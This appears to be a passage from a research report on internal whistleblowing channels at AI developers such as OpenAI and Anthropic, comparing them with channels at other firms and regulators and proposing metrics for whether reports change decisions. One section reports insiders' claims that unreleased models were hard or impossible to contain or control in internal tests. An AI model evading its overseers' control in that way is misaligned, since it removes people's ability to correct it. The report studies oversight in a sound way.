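| Question to answer | Did someone break a law or policy? | Are the right people deciding, with enough information? |
| Feedback | Normally an update within 30 days | Notice when the review ends |
| Possible referral to the board | Audit Committee | Safety and Security Committee |

The policy describes the safety review as "not considered a formal investigation". This is partly reasonable, because compliance officers can rarely judge whether a model is safe, and experts can disagree without anyone having done wrong. But the review is poorly suited to cases where the right people have the right information and make a bad decision. The head of Wells Fargo's branch division had authority over the sales goals and had been told in letters that they were causing the cheating. A reviewer who asked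 only whether she was the right person to decide and had enough information might have closed the case.

It is also unclear how OpenAI would handle a breach of its Preparedness Framework. The policy lists noncompliance with the framework as a safety concern, which gets the informal review. But it treats breaches of AI safety law as misconduct, and SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its published safety framework. An engineer who learned that the company had skipped a promised test would therefore have a good argument for a formal investigation, but the policy does not state this explicitly.

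The main text of the policy does not commit OpenAI to monthly updates on safety concerns or quarterly reports to directors. OpenAI may provide both anyway, and SB 53 requires it to notify covered employees of their rights. But someone who relied on the policy alone could wait months for an update without realising that the law entitled them to one.

The policy prohibits retaliation, including subtle forms such as isolating someone, but its definition of retaliation excludes "honest feedback or performance management". It also states that staff may go to an outside authority without informing the company, and mentions the California Attorney General's hotline. But the policy may not be enforceable in court. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) warns that internal policies create no legal rights unless they explicitly state that they do, and that American technology companies typically keep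 the right to dismiss staff at will. Protection against dismissal therefore depends mostly on statutes such as SB 53, which cover fewer people and fewer dangers than the policy.

### What the other developers disclose

Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists three channels for staff: an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for reporting possible violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The RSP sets out Anthropic's safety commitments for increasingly capable models.

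In December 2025 Anthropic published the rules for its anonymous reporting channel. According to a review by AIWI, they cover only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and Anthropic deals with other misconduct under policies it has not published. The channel seems to be open to research partners and outside evaluation organisations, which SB 53 does not protect. Reports go through a system supplied by the hotline vendor NAVEX to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer knows the RSP well but is also responsible for carrying it out, so a report of a breach may partly concern the officer's own work.

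The narrow scope matters most when a danger is new. An Anthropic engineer who finds a risk that the RSP does not address may have no breach to report. The engineer could raise the risk in the general forum, but Anthropic describes only the RSP channel as anonymous.

Much less is known about the other companies. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, asked them whether they had a whistleblowing policy and whether it was public. The answers were voluntary and self-reported. The institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) found no public policy specific to Google DeepMind, whose staff use the channels in Google's general code of conduct. Meta is not among the five companies whose answers appear in the institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025).

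xAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had a policy but kept it private because it applied only to xAI employees. This is a weak reason, since most company policies apply mainly to the company's own people. Outsiders want to read them to judge whether a warning would get a fair hearing.

AIWI's *AI Companies* rates these five developers and the French company Mistral on how much they disclose. A company reaches the lowest level by revealing that it has a policy, the second by publishing the policy, and the highest by publishing evidence of results, such as the number of reports, the problems corrected and the share of reporters who later left. All six reach the lowest level, only OpenAI reaches the second, and none reaches the highest. Anthropic's rating seems to leave out the policy the company published in December 2025, although including it might not have changed the rating,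 since the policy covers only RSP breaches.

| Company | What it has published | Safety concerns staff can report | Who reviews them | Results published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Full policy | Any risk of harm from its technology | Compliance team with experts | No |
| Anthropic | Rules for RSP breaches | RSP breaches anonymously; others in a general forum | Responsible Scaling Officer, for RSP breaches | No |
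| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct | Not clear | Not clear | No |
| Meta | That a policy exists | Not clear | Not clear | No |
| xAI | That a policy exists | Not clear | Not clear | No |

AIWI campaigns for companies to publish more, but its ratings do not measure whether a channel works, so a company could reach the highest level by publishing figures that show widespread retaliation. Publishing results would not be an unusual burden. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54 percent published statistics on their whistleblowing cases. It also notes that Google ranked among the bottom three in an evaluation of more than 70 companies' systems in the Netherlands.

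### What AI staff wanted, and what they say now

In June 2024, AI staff published an open letter known as the "right to warn" letter. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems* reports that they wanted companies to promise not to retaliate against criticism about risks, and to create an anonymous system for raising concerns. According to the letter, as quoted by AIWI, these concerns would go to the company's board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.

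OpenAI responded that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee led by board members, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The hotline was about two months old. The company was using the existence of a channel to reassure outsiders, much as 21st Century Fox had. This only partly supports the reassurance hypothesis, because it does not show that OpenAI ignored the reports it received.

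The companies did make one change staff had wanted, to their non-disparagement terms. OpenAI backed down on its terms and released most former employees from them, and Anthropic removed such terms from its standard agreements, according to AIWI.

OpenAI's current policy only partly meets the letter's request. It lets people report anonymously, but the Compliance team decides whether a safety concern goes to the board, and no independent organisation receives it automatically. Under SB 53, covered employees' reports should reach the directors whatever the Compliance team decides.

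There is little evidence on whether staff trust these channels. AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier developers, and found that a large share did not know about or understand their company's internal system. One respondent to its anonymous survey expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal for using official channels. One former insider said that managers automatically learned which employees had attended training on whistleblowing. These accounts are plausible, but AIWI does not say how many people it interviewed or surveyed, and people with bad experiences may have been more willing to talk.

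A larger survey that AIWI designed with Coventry University may help. It is for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and covers what concerns they could raise, what stops them and how their company evaluates concerns. To exclude impostors without asking for names, the researchers use controlled recruitment, questions that only industry staff should be able to answer, and checks for contradictory responses. AIWI has promised a report.

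Every question in the survey is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer, so the results may be hard to break down by company. The researchers also promise "no metadata collection" on the survey page, but then explain that they monitor metadata about how people complete the survey. They probably mean answering patterns rather than anything that identifies a person, but the wording could deter the cautious employees whose views are most needed.

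AIWI also cites research in which internal whistleblowers accounted for over 90 percent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws, and suggests that reporting internally may increase the risk of retaliation. The figure alone is not enough to establish this, because most people report internally first. Even among people who received SEC awards, about three-quarters had done so. To compare the risks, researchers would need to know the retaliation rate for internal reporters and the rate for external reporters.

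### Dismissals at OpenAI

Two sets of dismissals in 2026 may have affected trust more than the wording of any policy. One was OpenAI's January dismissal of the safety executive who had objected to a product launch and, according to Sayidali and colleagues, had also raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to the concerns she had raised, and she denies the misconduct it alleged.

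SB 53 would probably not settle this dispute, because harm to children from a consumer product could be very serious without fitting the Act's definition of a catastrophic risk. The executive would then have to either show that she had reported a breach of law or rely on other employment rules. OpenAI's policy also recommends raising safety concerns in ordinary discussions about products and launches. An employee who follows that advice may have no formal report to point to if the company later dismisses them.

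Around the end of September, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said its investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to a statement in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The researchers, however, believe OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety, according to Huo's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

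According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought in METR, a nonprofit, to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak said that talking to it was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems open to monitoring. In their letter about the dismissals, the researchers wrote that he removed sensitive details before sharing material. Wang said she had opened an executive's e-mail by accident and reported it within minutes, according to the commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026).

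OpenAI said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It has not published the information it says the researchers mishandled, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Koch is sure that OpenAI polices its safety staff more strictly than its own conduct, but as the founder of AIWI he is an advocate in this dispute.

The case suggests that the channels do not fit the way safety staff work. OpenAI's policy and SB 53 both protect reports to government authorities, but neither gives similar protection to a warning sent to a private evaluator such as METR. OpenAI's policy also classes unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct and asks staff to report it. An employee who has spoken candidly to an evaluator may therefore hesitate to contact the Compliance team, which could investigate the conversation.

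The researchers sent their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and warned that the company's statements about them had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly. Twenty House Democrats then asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and keep a model paused until independent oversight existed, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

### Doubts about unreleased models

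*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported in November that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. The Axios article draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who said the models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want companies to stop training new models. Employees also told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

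The article cannot show how common these doubts are, because two dozen people are a small fraction of the companies' staff and were not a random sample. The article also describes debates rather than formal reports, so it is not direct evidence that the companies' reporting channels failed.

The debates are encouraging in one respect, because the leaders of both companies evidently know about these fears, and a channel is most useful for telling decision-makers something they do not know. In September Anthropic's alignment lead, Evan Hubinger, wrote that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. That month the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger publicly agreed, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Where people can speak this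 openly, a low number of formal reports might mean that staff rarely need the channel. But a new employee or a contractor may be afraid to write things that a senior researcher can write safely.

A report can also be heard without changing a decision. The employees who spoke to Mills about profits doubted that executives would act on a warning, and a hotline that leads back to the same executives would do little about that. Reports to the board might help more, if directors were willing to overrule management.

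OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that the company's responsibility starts in training. It said it may slow down or hold back even when doing so has drawbacks, and cited delays in the initial training of a recent model, which allowed more time for security.

Anthropic's point about internal models also applies to reporting. Some staff favour keeping the most capable models for use inside the companies. Customers and independent researchers would then have fewer chances to find faults, so warnings from insiders would matter more.

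If staff warnings caused the slower releases and delayed training, these changes fit the warning hypothesis. Neither company cites a staff report as the cause in its reply, and open debate, the year's security incidents or outside pressure could also explain the changes. OpenAI's directors may be able to find out the cause from the quarterly reports that SB 53 requires, but the Act does not require the company to publish them.

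## What separates the channels that led to action from those that did not

No leading AI developer publishes what happened to its staff's reports, so the evidence on what makes a channel work has to come from other companies and regulators. The table compares their channels with those now open to AI insiders.

| Channel | Run by | Can it investigate? | Can it punish? | Share of reports that led to action | What the public can see |
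|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company hotlines (NAVEX customers) | The company, usually with a vendor | Yes | Yes, its own staff | A little under 40% of reports that investigators decided | The vendor's combined figures |
| Wells Fargo's EthicsLine, 2009 | The bank | Yes | Yes, its own staff | 36 departures per 100 sales cases | Figures from later inquiries |
| National authorities surveyed by NEIWA | Governments | 57% of them | 39% of them | Not known | Varies by country |
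| Germany's federal reporting office | Federal Office of Justice | No, but it can demand information | No | 0.3% of reports received (known measures only) | Reports and transfers, not corrections |
| SEC | US government | Yes | Yes | About 0.3% of ordinary tips earned an award | Tips and awards, not investigations |
| FCA | UK regulator | Yes | Yes | 42% of closed reports | Outcomes in broad categories |
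| AI developers' own channels | The company | Yes | Yes, and it can delay a model | Not published | At most, the policy |
| California Attorney General | State government | Possible breaches of law | Breaches of law only | No figures yet | A yearly summary from 2027 |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | Yes | Yes, under the AI Act | No figures | Nothing on use |

### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

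The shares in the table have different denominators, so they cannot show which channel works best. The German figure includes many messages that were not insider reports, such as complaints about neighbours, although since October 2024 the office has recorded clear cases of these as requests for advice. The FCA counts only closed reports and treats a request for information as action. The company figure leaves out reports that investigators could not reach a conclusion about.

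The German office's figure depends heavily on what counts as action and which reports are counted. Its 0.3 percent is the share of reports received that are known to have led to a corrective measure. Counting investigations as action, and dividing by reports closed instead of reports received, raises the figure to about 9 percent. Leaving out inadmissible reports as well raises it to 17 percent. The SEC's figure is also about 0.3 percent, but this is a coincidence, because it compares the number of people paid in a year with the number of tips that arrived that year.

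Some published percentages show that a regulator relies on reports, but not how often it acts on them. In *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, Heese and Leonelli (2025) studied more than a million tips to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace-safety regulator, and note that tips trigger about 22 percent of its inspections. At that rate, 220 out of 1,000 inspections would start with a tip, whether OSHA had received 300 tips or 30,000.

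### Answering a smaller question

The power to investigate and punish explains part of the difference, but it did not prevent the two worst failures. In the Wells Fargo and Madoff cases, the people who received the reports looked into narrower questions than the reports raised. Wells Fargo's investigators asked whether a particular employee had broken the rules, the bank's federal examiners asked whether the hotline followed its procedures, and the SEC's staff looked for lesser offences than a Ponzi scheme. They could all finish these inquiries and close the file while the fraud continued. OpenAI's informal review of safety concerns carries a similar risk.

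Resolving the smaller question also often costs less. Dismissing a dishonest employee costs a company little, but giving up a sales plan or delaying a product may cost it a lot. Kölbel cites research suggesting that internal investigations mostly serve the company's own interests, especially avoiding liability. An authority, at least in law, is supposed to end the wrongdoing. The channels with the best record of action had the power to act and mostly dealt with problems that cost them little to fix.

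### Filtering or absorbing

A channel that acts on few reports may be sorting through many weak ones to find the few that are strong. Or it may take in warnings and do nothing about them, while insiders believe they have alerted someone.

The share of reports a channel acts on does not show how many serious ones it missed. Suppose two channels each receive 1,000 reports and act on 10, all of them serious. If the first received 12 serious reports and the second received 200, the first missed 2 and the second missed 190, though both acted on 1 percent of their reports. To tell the channels apart, one would need to know why they closed the other 990 and what happened to the most serious reports.

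| Channel | Why it closed reports | What happened to the gravest reports | Reading favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company hotlines | Mostly because investigators did not confirm the allegation | Investigators confirmed 83% of reports of imminent threats, but companies took no action on 22% of confirmed safety problems | Filtering for staff misconduct, less clear for dangers |
| Wells Fargo | Investigators had decided the case against one employee | The 2004 report on the sales goals apparently never reached the board | Absorbing |
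| German office | 59% of closures were out of scope and 13% lacked substance | It received very few | Mostly filtering |
| SEC | Not published | Staff failed to act on the Madoff warnings, before the current programme | Absorbing then, unclear now |
| FCA | 3% showed no harm, while 53% "informed" its work | Not published | Unclear |

The German office provides the best evidence of filtering because it recorded the reasons for most of its closures. Its staff also tried to strengthen weak reports by going back to the sender in 193 of the 272 sampled cases, almost always to ask for more information or evidence. Law enforcement normally drops many cases too. Kölbel notes that German prosecutors closed 31.5 percent of their proceedings in 2024 because they could not confirm the allegation, and 32.7 percent because the matter was minor.

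However, the office filters reports by legal scope rather than importance, and it closed only one as insignificant. It can therefore let through a report of a trivial breach of a listed rule while excluding a warning of grave danger that breaks no rule. The office also closes some well-founded reports to protect the insider's identity, so those warnings go no further.

The evidence that the SEC filters reports comes from Call, Martin and colleagues (2018), who found in *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* that cases involving whistleblowers ended in heavier penalties. This suggests that at least some strong reports get through. But the study compared enforcement actions only with one another, so it cannot show how many good warnings led to no action. A regulator that pursued ten strong tips and ignored a hundred others could produce the same result.

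Wells Fargo's record shows that a channel can act on a large share of reports and still fail to heed a warning. Filtering probably accounts for most of the reports that lead nowhere, but the damaging failures at Wells Fargo and in the Madoff case were unheeded warnings. Such warnings may be too rare to have much effect on the percentage of reports acted on.

### Deterrence without visible action

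A channel might also do good without acting on any reports, and none of the figures above would include that benefit. For example, the colleague who copied last year's brake-test results might have run the tests properly if he had expected the technician to report him.

In *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting*, Wilde (2017) studied 317 large listed American companies whose employees had complained between 2003 and 2010 to OSHA, which also handles retaliation complaints. Wilde compared them with similar companies that had no known complaint, according to Newswise's *Whistleblowers Make a Difference*. After the complaints, these companies had fewer accounting irregularities and avoided tax less aggressively than the others. The difference lasted for at least two years after the year of the complaint. Wilde's abstract describes the decreases as significant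 but does not give their size.

The deterrent in this study was a formal external channel, although it was for complaints about retaliation rather than reports of fraud. The channel rarely led to a ruling for the whistleblower. By 2008 the Labor Department had decided for the whistleblower in only 17 of 1,273 complaints (1.3 percent) under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, according to a *Wall Street Journal* figure quoted in *Does Whistleblowing Pay?* (Bowen, 2016), though some of the other complaints may have ended in settlements. Wilde suggests that a complaint warns managers that the SEC or another regulator may now look at them more closely. If so, even a failed complaint can make them more careful.

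The accused companies might have improved even without the complaints. POGO's *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct* points out that they had been more likely than others to misreport beforehand, and unusually bad records often improve on their own. But some of the comparison companies probably had whistleblowers whom Wilde could not observe, which would make the effect look smaller than it was.

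Berger and Lee studied how the threat of a report affects fraud, rather than what happens after a report. According to Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work*, they analysed more than 1,800 companies from 2008 to 2014. At companies already subject to state laws that rewarded people for reporting securities fraud, the estimated probability of fraud fell by 12 percent between 2008 and 2010. At the others, it fell by up to 22 percent after the Dodd-Frank Act introduced the SEC's whistleblower awards.

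This is more direct evidence that a formal channel can deter fraud, at least one that pays whistleblowers. But the percentages are relative, so a 20 percent fall would reduce a 5 percent probability of fraud to 4 percent. Berger and Lee estimated the probability of fraud with a score calculated from companies' accounts, because nobody can count undetected fraud. The score depends partly on business performance and outside financing, which changed for many reasons after the financial crisis. Comparing the two groups of companies reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

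The most dramatic example of deterrence came from a leak by Heinrich Kieber, a former computer technician at LGT Bank in Liechtenstein, who sold customer files to German intelligence for about €4.2 million. The leak became public on February 14, 2008, when police raided the premises of Deutsche Post's chief executive and detained him on charges of tax evasion.

Johannesen and Stolper (2017), in *The Deterrence Effect of Whistleblowing*, compared foreign-owned deposits in 15 tax havens with those in 23 other banking centres. Deposits in the two groups had grown at similar rates before the leak, but in the first quarter of 2008 those in the havens fell by more than 10 percent relative to the others. Deposits between banks, which play no obvious part in tax evasion, showed no comparable gap.

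Shares in Swiss banks with known links to tax evasion also lost 2.2 percent more of their value over four days than general market movements would predict. The excess loss was 6.1 percent for the banks that US prosecutors later investigated, while Swiss banks without known links had no unusual losses. The early financial crisis is therefore unlikely to explain the results.

How much tax evasion the leak prevented is less certain. Deposits in the havens mostly stopped growing while those elsewhere continued to rise, but some customers may have moved their money to another country or into shares without declaring it. Later leaks also had much less effect. The first reduced the researchers' index of haven deposits by about 12 points relative to other countries, compared with about 2.5 points for the others. The journal version, by Johannesen and Stolper (2021), also reports smaller effects from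 later leaks. The researchers infer that tax evaders learned from the first leak about a risk they had hardly considered, and learned little more from later ones.

This is weak support for formal channels, because Kieber sold the files outside any reporting channel and the police then acted on them very publicly. A company hotline gives wrongdoers less to fear, particularly if they know a friendly manager reads the reports. Deterrence also works only on people who know they are doing something wrong, so it would have little effect on executives who believe a dangerous product is safe.

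### Reports that go to the wrong place

A weak channel could be worse than none if it receives a warning that would otherwise have gone to someone able to act. Kölbel suspects this is happening in Germany, where surveys suggest that companies' internal channels receive far more reports than the federal office does. Kölbel argues that the internal channels may be taking many of the most informative reports, which companies can then handle in their own interest.

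The federal office's records cannot settle the question. The office's staff knew something about earlier events inside the organisation in 91 of the 272 sampled cases. Insiders had told a superior in 41 of these, but had used the internal reporting office in only 6. Perhaps few people use internal channels, or most who do are satisfied. Others may have given up after the company ignored them, and so would not appear in the records. Kölbel acknowledges that too little is known about how companies handle reports to judge the effect of the competition.

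If external reports lead to correction more often than internal ones, internal channels do more harm when they divert reports from outside bodies. The usual evidence that external reports work better is a 1998 study by Dworkin and Baucus of 33 employees whose employers had wrongfully fired them for reporting. As Vandekerckhove and Phillips (2017) recount in *Whistleblowing as a protracted process*, those who reported externally were more likely to trigger investigations and remedies. But most of the internal reporters had gone directly to managers involved in the wrongdoing, so the comparison is little help in judging an independent internal channel. The external reporters also had stronger evidence. And because the sample included only fired employees, it left out successful internal reports, where the company fixed the problem and kept the employee.

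An internal channel can also divert a report temporarily. Vandekerckhove and Phillips examined 868 callers to a British advice line who had already raised a concern. They had made 1,516 attempts to get someone to act, 81 percent of them inside the organisation. About 60 percent of third attempts still went to an internal recipient. In 86 percent of cases the wrongdoing was recurring, so each failed attempt gave it more time to continue. The sample probably overstates the problem, because people whose managers respond well have little reason to call an advice line.

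The order of these attempts also makes it harder for a hotline to protect its users. Most callers who had used a specialist channel, such as a hotline or compliance office, had told a manager first, so the manager could easily guess who made the later report even if the hotline kept the name secret. Someone who reports to a weak channel may therefore risk retaliation without getting the problem corrected.

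Some evidence suggests that internal channels can lead people to external ones. Vandekerckhove and Phillips cite a survey of British health service staff in which those who had followed their employer's whistleblowing procedure were more likely than others to report outside the organisation when internal recipients were ineffective or retaliated.

American companies had the opposite worry and argued that the SEC's awards would undermine their internal channels. But according to Baloria, Marquardt and Wiedman (2015), the companies that lobbied against the programme had weaker internal channels than those that did not. The lobbying companies' channels were less independent and placed less emphasis on reporting accounting fraud. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting* (2018) reports that American shares did better than Canadian and global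 benchmarks around key dates in the programme's introduction. This suggests that investors expected the benefits to exceed the costs, but it does not measure how many reports moved from companies to the SEC.

### Whether outsiders relax

False reassurance can harm people who have never heard of the channel. If regulators or investors watch a company less closely because it has a hotline, a dangerous practice may last longer. Wells Fargo's procedures reassured its examiners, but one case cannot show how common this is.

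Environmental regulation offers a closer statistical test. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for facilities that audit themselves and disclose their violations. Toffel and Short (2011) found in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* that regulators shifted enforcement away from companies that self-disclosed. *Self-Policing and Targeted Enforcement* cites an earlier finding that disclosure made a future inspection less likely.

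The regulators' trust seems to have been justified, because the companies that disclosed violations later improved their compliance and environmental performance. In the working-paper version, Toffel and Short found strong evidence of lighter scrutiny and less accidental pollution only at facilities with clean records. Regulators apparently did not ease their scrutiny of facilities with a history of violations, which is some evidence that not every sign of self-policing misleads them.

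But opening a hotline, unlike disclosing a violation, does not require a company to admit anything that could hurt it. These findings therefore do not show whether regulators relax when a company merely has a reporting channel. Testing that would require comparing inspections at similar companies before and after some of them opened one.

Research on auditors is also indirect. Lee, Qin and a co-author found that audit fees were higher at companies facing external whistleblowing allegations, whether or not the allegations had substance. This suggests that a report makes auditors more watchful, but it does not show how they respond to a channel that has produced no reports. Rahmatdi (2023) comes closer in the dissertation *Corporate whistleblowing systems in the digital era*, which studies European companies that introduced reporting systems and finds that these systems, especially web-based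 ones, may affect audit fees. But fees are an ambiguous measure of vigilance, because an auditor might charge less after doing less work or after finding the company easier to audit.

Rahmatdi also found that companies' decisions to adopt web-based platforms depended partly on what other companies in the same country did, as Meyer and Rowan's theory would predict. When employees posted more negative comments about their employer online, companies tended to use their published reports to defend their internal communication channels. This is evidence that companies use these channels to reassure outsiders, but it does not show that outsiders believe them.

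## Measures that could tell a working AI channel from an empty one

Some outsiders give a company credit just for having a reporting channel. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a rating of AI companies' published safety plans, gave Microsoft 75 percent for a "strong speak-up culture". The evidence was Microsoft's own statement that staff could use its existing channels anonymously and with protection from retaliation. A useful measure would distinguish a working channel, where reports change what the company does, from an empty one, where they don't.

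### Why the usual counts fail

The number of reports is the easiest figure to publish but one of the hardest to interpret. Case IQ, which sells case-management software, tells companies that the number should be neither very high nor extremely low.

A rise in whistleblowing claims can be hard to explain, as a 2026 dispute in Britain shows. Workers there can bring a claim to an employment tribunal if they believe an employer dismissed or mistreated them for reporting wrongdoing. Ollivent (2026), in *Employment tribunal claims*, listed 6,842 such claims in one year, up from 2,928 the year before. Hodge (2026) reported in *UK experts divided over sudden rise in whistleblower reports* that experts could not tell whether the rise came from successful channels and legal protection, poor corporate governance, or AI that makes complaining quicker.

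Much of the rise in claims may not be real. The Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) breaks claims down by type only for cases on a new computer system, which tribunals are adopting gradually. It warns that comparing these counts with the previous year's is "meaningless" until the numbers stabilise. RSM UK's *Whistleblowing in the UK* had described a jump from 547 claims to 2,906 as "a striking fivefold increase". RSM UK dates the 2,906 claims to 2024/25, while Ollivent gives almost the same number for 2023/24, so Ollivent's year labels are probably one year too early.

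The complete figures show a smaller increase. Claims of all types brought by individuals rose 28 percent from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, according to the Ministry of Justice. Whistleblowing claims may have grown faster, since Ollivent's table shows 27 of them for every 100 unfair-dismissal claims in the first year and 33 in the second. The new computer system affects a ratio less than a count, although the tribunals that joined later may have a different mix of cases.

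Some evidence suggests that AI has made complaining easier. The Employment Tribunals' *Applications for interim relief* (2026) reports that tribunals across Great Britain used to receive perhaps 20 emergency requests a year to keep a job or its pay until the full hearing, and that most offices now receive about that many each month. Most are whistleblowing cases, many show signs of AI use and few succeed. In a survey by the insurance broker Gallagher, described in Actuarial Post's *1 in 3 employers link AI to rising workplace disputes*, a third of the employers who had seen more bullying, harassment or discrimination disputes named AI-assisted complaints as a cause. But employers may be too ready to blame AI for complaints they dislike. AI also cannot explain the longer trend, since Hodge (2024) reports that whistleblowing claims rose 92 percent between 2015 and 2023, mostly before chatbots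 were in wide use.

The success rate is also inconclusive. The law firm Halborns' *More whistleblowing claims zero success why are they failing at tribunal* notes that none of 519 whistleblowing cases succeeded in one quarter of 2025/26. This could mean that people are bringing weaker claims, but employers often settle strong claims before a judge can rule. BCLP's *UK HR Two Minute Monthly employment cases and news March 2026* (2026) reports that the law began treating complaints of sexual harassment as whistleblowing disclosures in April. This change may also soon increase the number of claims.

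Even a perfect count of these claims would be a strange measure of success, because people bring them when they believe they lost a job or suffered in their career because they reported. A rise in reports to a company's own channel is a better sign, and U4's *Responses to common challenges encountered when establishing internal whistleblowing mechanisms* cites Stubben and Welch's findings as a reason to encourage such reports. But the same three explanations apply to an AI developer, whose staff have powerful writing tools.

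The substantiation rate has a different weakness because a company can raise it by turning away difficult reports. Suppose a channel receives 60 simple reports, of which investigators confirm 36, and 40 difficult ones, of which they confirm 10. Its substantiation rate is 46 percent. If the company rules the difficult reports inadmissible, the rate rises to 60 percent, but investigators never examine the 10 difficult reports they would have confirmed. At an AI developer, the difficult reports are likely to include technical judgments about whether a model is safe.

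### Transparency International's framework

Nowers and Terracol (2025) propose a much fuller set of 74 indicators in *Monitoring Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, published by Transparency International: 34 on reports, 20 on complaints of retaliation, 12 on awareness and trust among staff, and 8 on the channel's resources. Companies can use the framework to monitor themselves, and regulators can use it to write questionnaires and combine the answers from many organisations.

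Several of the indicators would show problems that the usual counts miss. A company would record why it ruled reports inadmissible and how many people appealed, so an outsider could see if it had turned away the 40 difficult reports. It would record "no wrongdoing was found" separately from "insufficient evidence to confirm wrongdoing". It would also count the reports that revealed an imminent risk, so warnings that arrive before any harm would count in the channel's favor.

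Another indicator is the number of reports that led the organisation to correct a systemic weakness, whether or not investigators found wrongdoing. For sales practices at Wells Fargo, that number would have been close to zero for years, despite all the employees the bank fired.

The framework is less suited to rare and serious dangers. It sorts reports by type but not by severity, so a warning about a dangerous model could be counted in the same total as a report of a blocked fire exit. It measures how long cases take, in bands from under 3 months to more than 24, but doesn't compare this with the time left before the harm. It counts the cases in which a company hired outside experts, but not those in which someone independent was in charge. Its survey records whether staff say they would report wrongdoing if they saw it, which may overstate how many actually would.

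A few indicators are also easy to misread or inflate. Nowers and Terracol suggest that a falling share of anonymous reports could show growing trust, but the share would also fall if frightened people stopped reporting. They recommend forecasting models to estimate the losses and damage to reputation that reports prevented, but a company could easily choose a flattering estimate.

The framework does not require companies to publish their results. Nowers and Terracol recommend an annual public report, but they mean the indicators mainly for data collection and warn that publishing some of them could expose a whistleblower.

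### Six measures that separate the two hypotheses

The measures below use some of the same data but focus on grave reports. A report is grave if what it alleges, if true, could seriously harm people outside the company. The recipient should decide this when the report arrives, from the allegation alone, because a company that waited for the result could relabel its failures as minor. The definition should include dangers that break no law. Using California's threshold for catastrophic risk would leave too few reports to count.

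| Measure | Formula | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent investigation | Grave reports investigated by someone independent ÷ all grave reports | Case files showing who investigated and whom they answer to |
| Changed decisions | Grave reports that changed a decision ÷ grave reports closed | Dated plans from before and after each report |
| Timeliness | Days from report to decision ÷ days from report to planned deployment | Dates of the report and decision, and the deployment date planned when the report arrived |
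| Willingness to report | Staff who reported a problem ÷ staff who saw one | An anonymous survey by an outside body |
| Retaliation | Share of reporters who suffered harm − share of similar colleagues who did | Personnel records and later interviews |
| Earlier warning | Incidents that someone had already reported to the channel ÷ all incidents known from other sources | A list of incidents compiled outside the company, and the channel's dated log |

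The warning hypothesis predicts that people with no stake in the result will investigate most grave reports. The reassurance hypothesis predicts that they will mostly get cases that cost the company little to resolve, such as a complaint about one manager. A company could inflate the share of grave reports that appear to be independently investigated by classing some as minor, hiring a law firm that hopes for more of its business, or giving a truly independent investigator a question too narrow to expose anything damaging. An auditor would need to read the investigators' instructions to catch narrow questions, and a sample of the reports classed as minor to catch misclassified ones.

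A changed decision, such as a postponed release, an extra test or a new restriction on who can use a model, is the most direct evidence of warning. Dismissing an employee would not count unless the plan changed too. Companies could cheat by counting trivial edits, by crediting a report with a delay they had already chosen, or by setting an unrealistically early release date and then moving it. Lodging dated plans with an outside body would make the last two tricks harder. Some serious reports are mistaken, so it is not always bad if only a small share of them change decisions. The company should also publish that share for the reports that investigators upheld. If it upholds several serious reports and changes nothing, it becomes much more plausible that the channel only reassures.

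A correct decision is of little use if it comes after the harm. A timeliness score can be calculated by dividing the days taken to reach a decision by the days left before deployment when the report was made, so a score below 1 means the decision came in time. If an engineer reports a danger 40 days before deployment, a decision after 30 days scores 0.75 and one after 60 days scores 1.5. NAVEX's median of 28 days to close a case would be fast enough for this report but too slow for one made a week before deployment. "Deployment" should include use inside the company, because developers may rely on a powerful model for months before customers see it. A company could improve its score by rejecting reports quickly, so a decision should count only if someone with the power to delay deployment gives written reasons. Reports made after deployment need a separate measure of how long the company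 takes to fix the problem.

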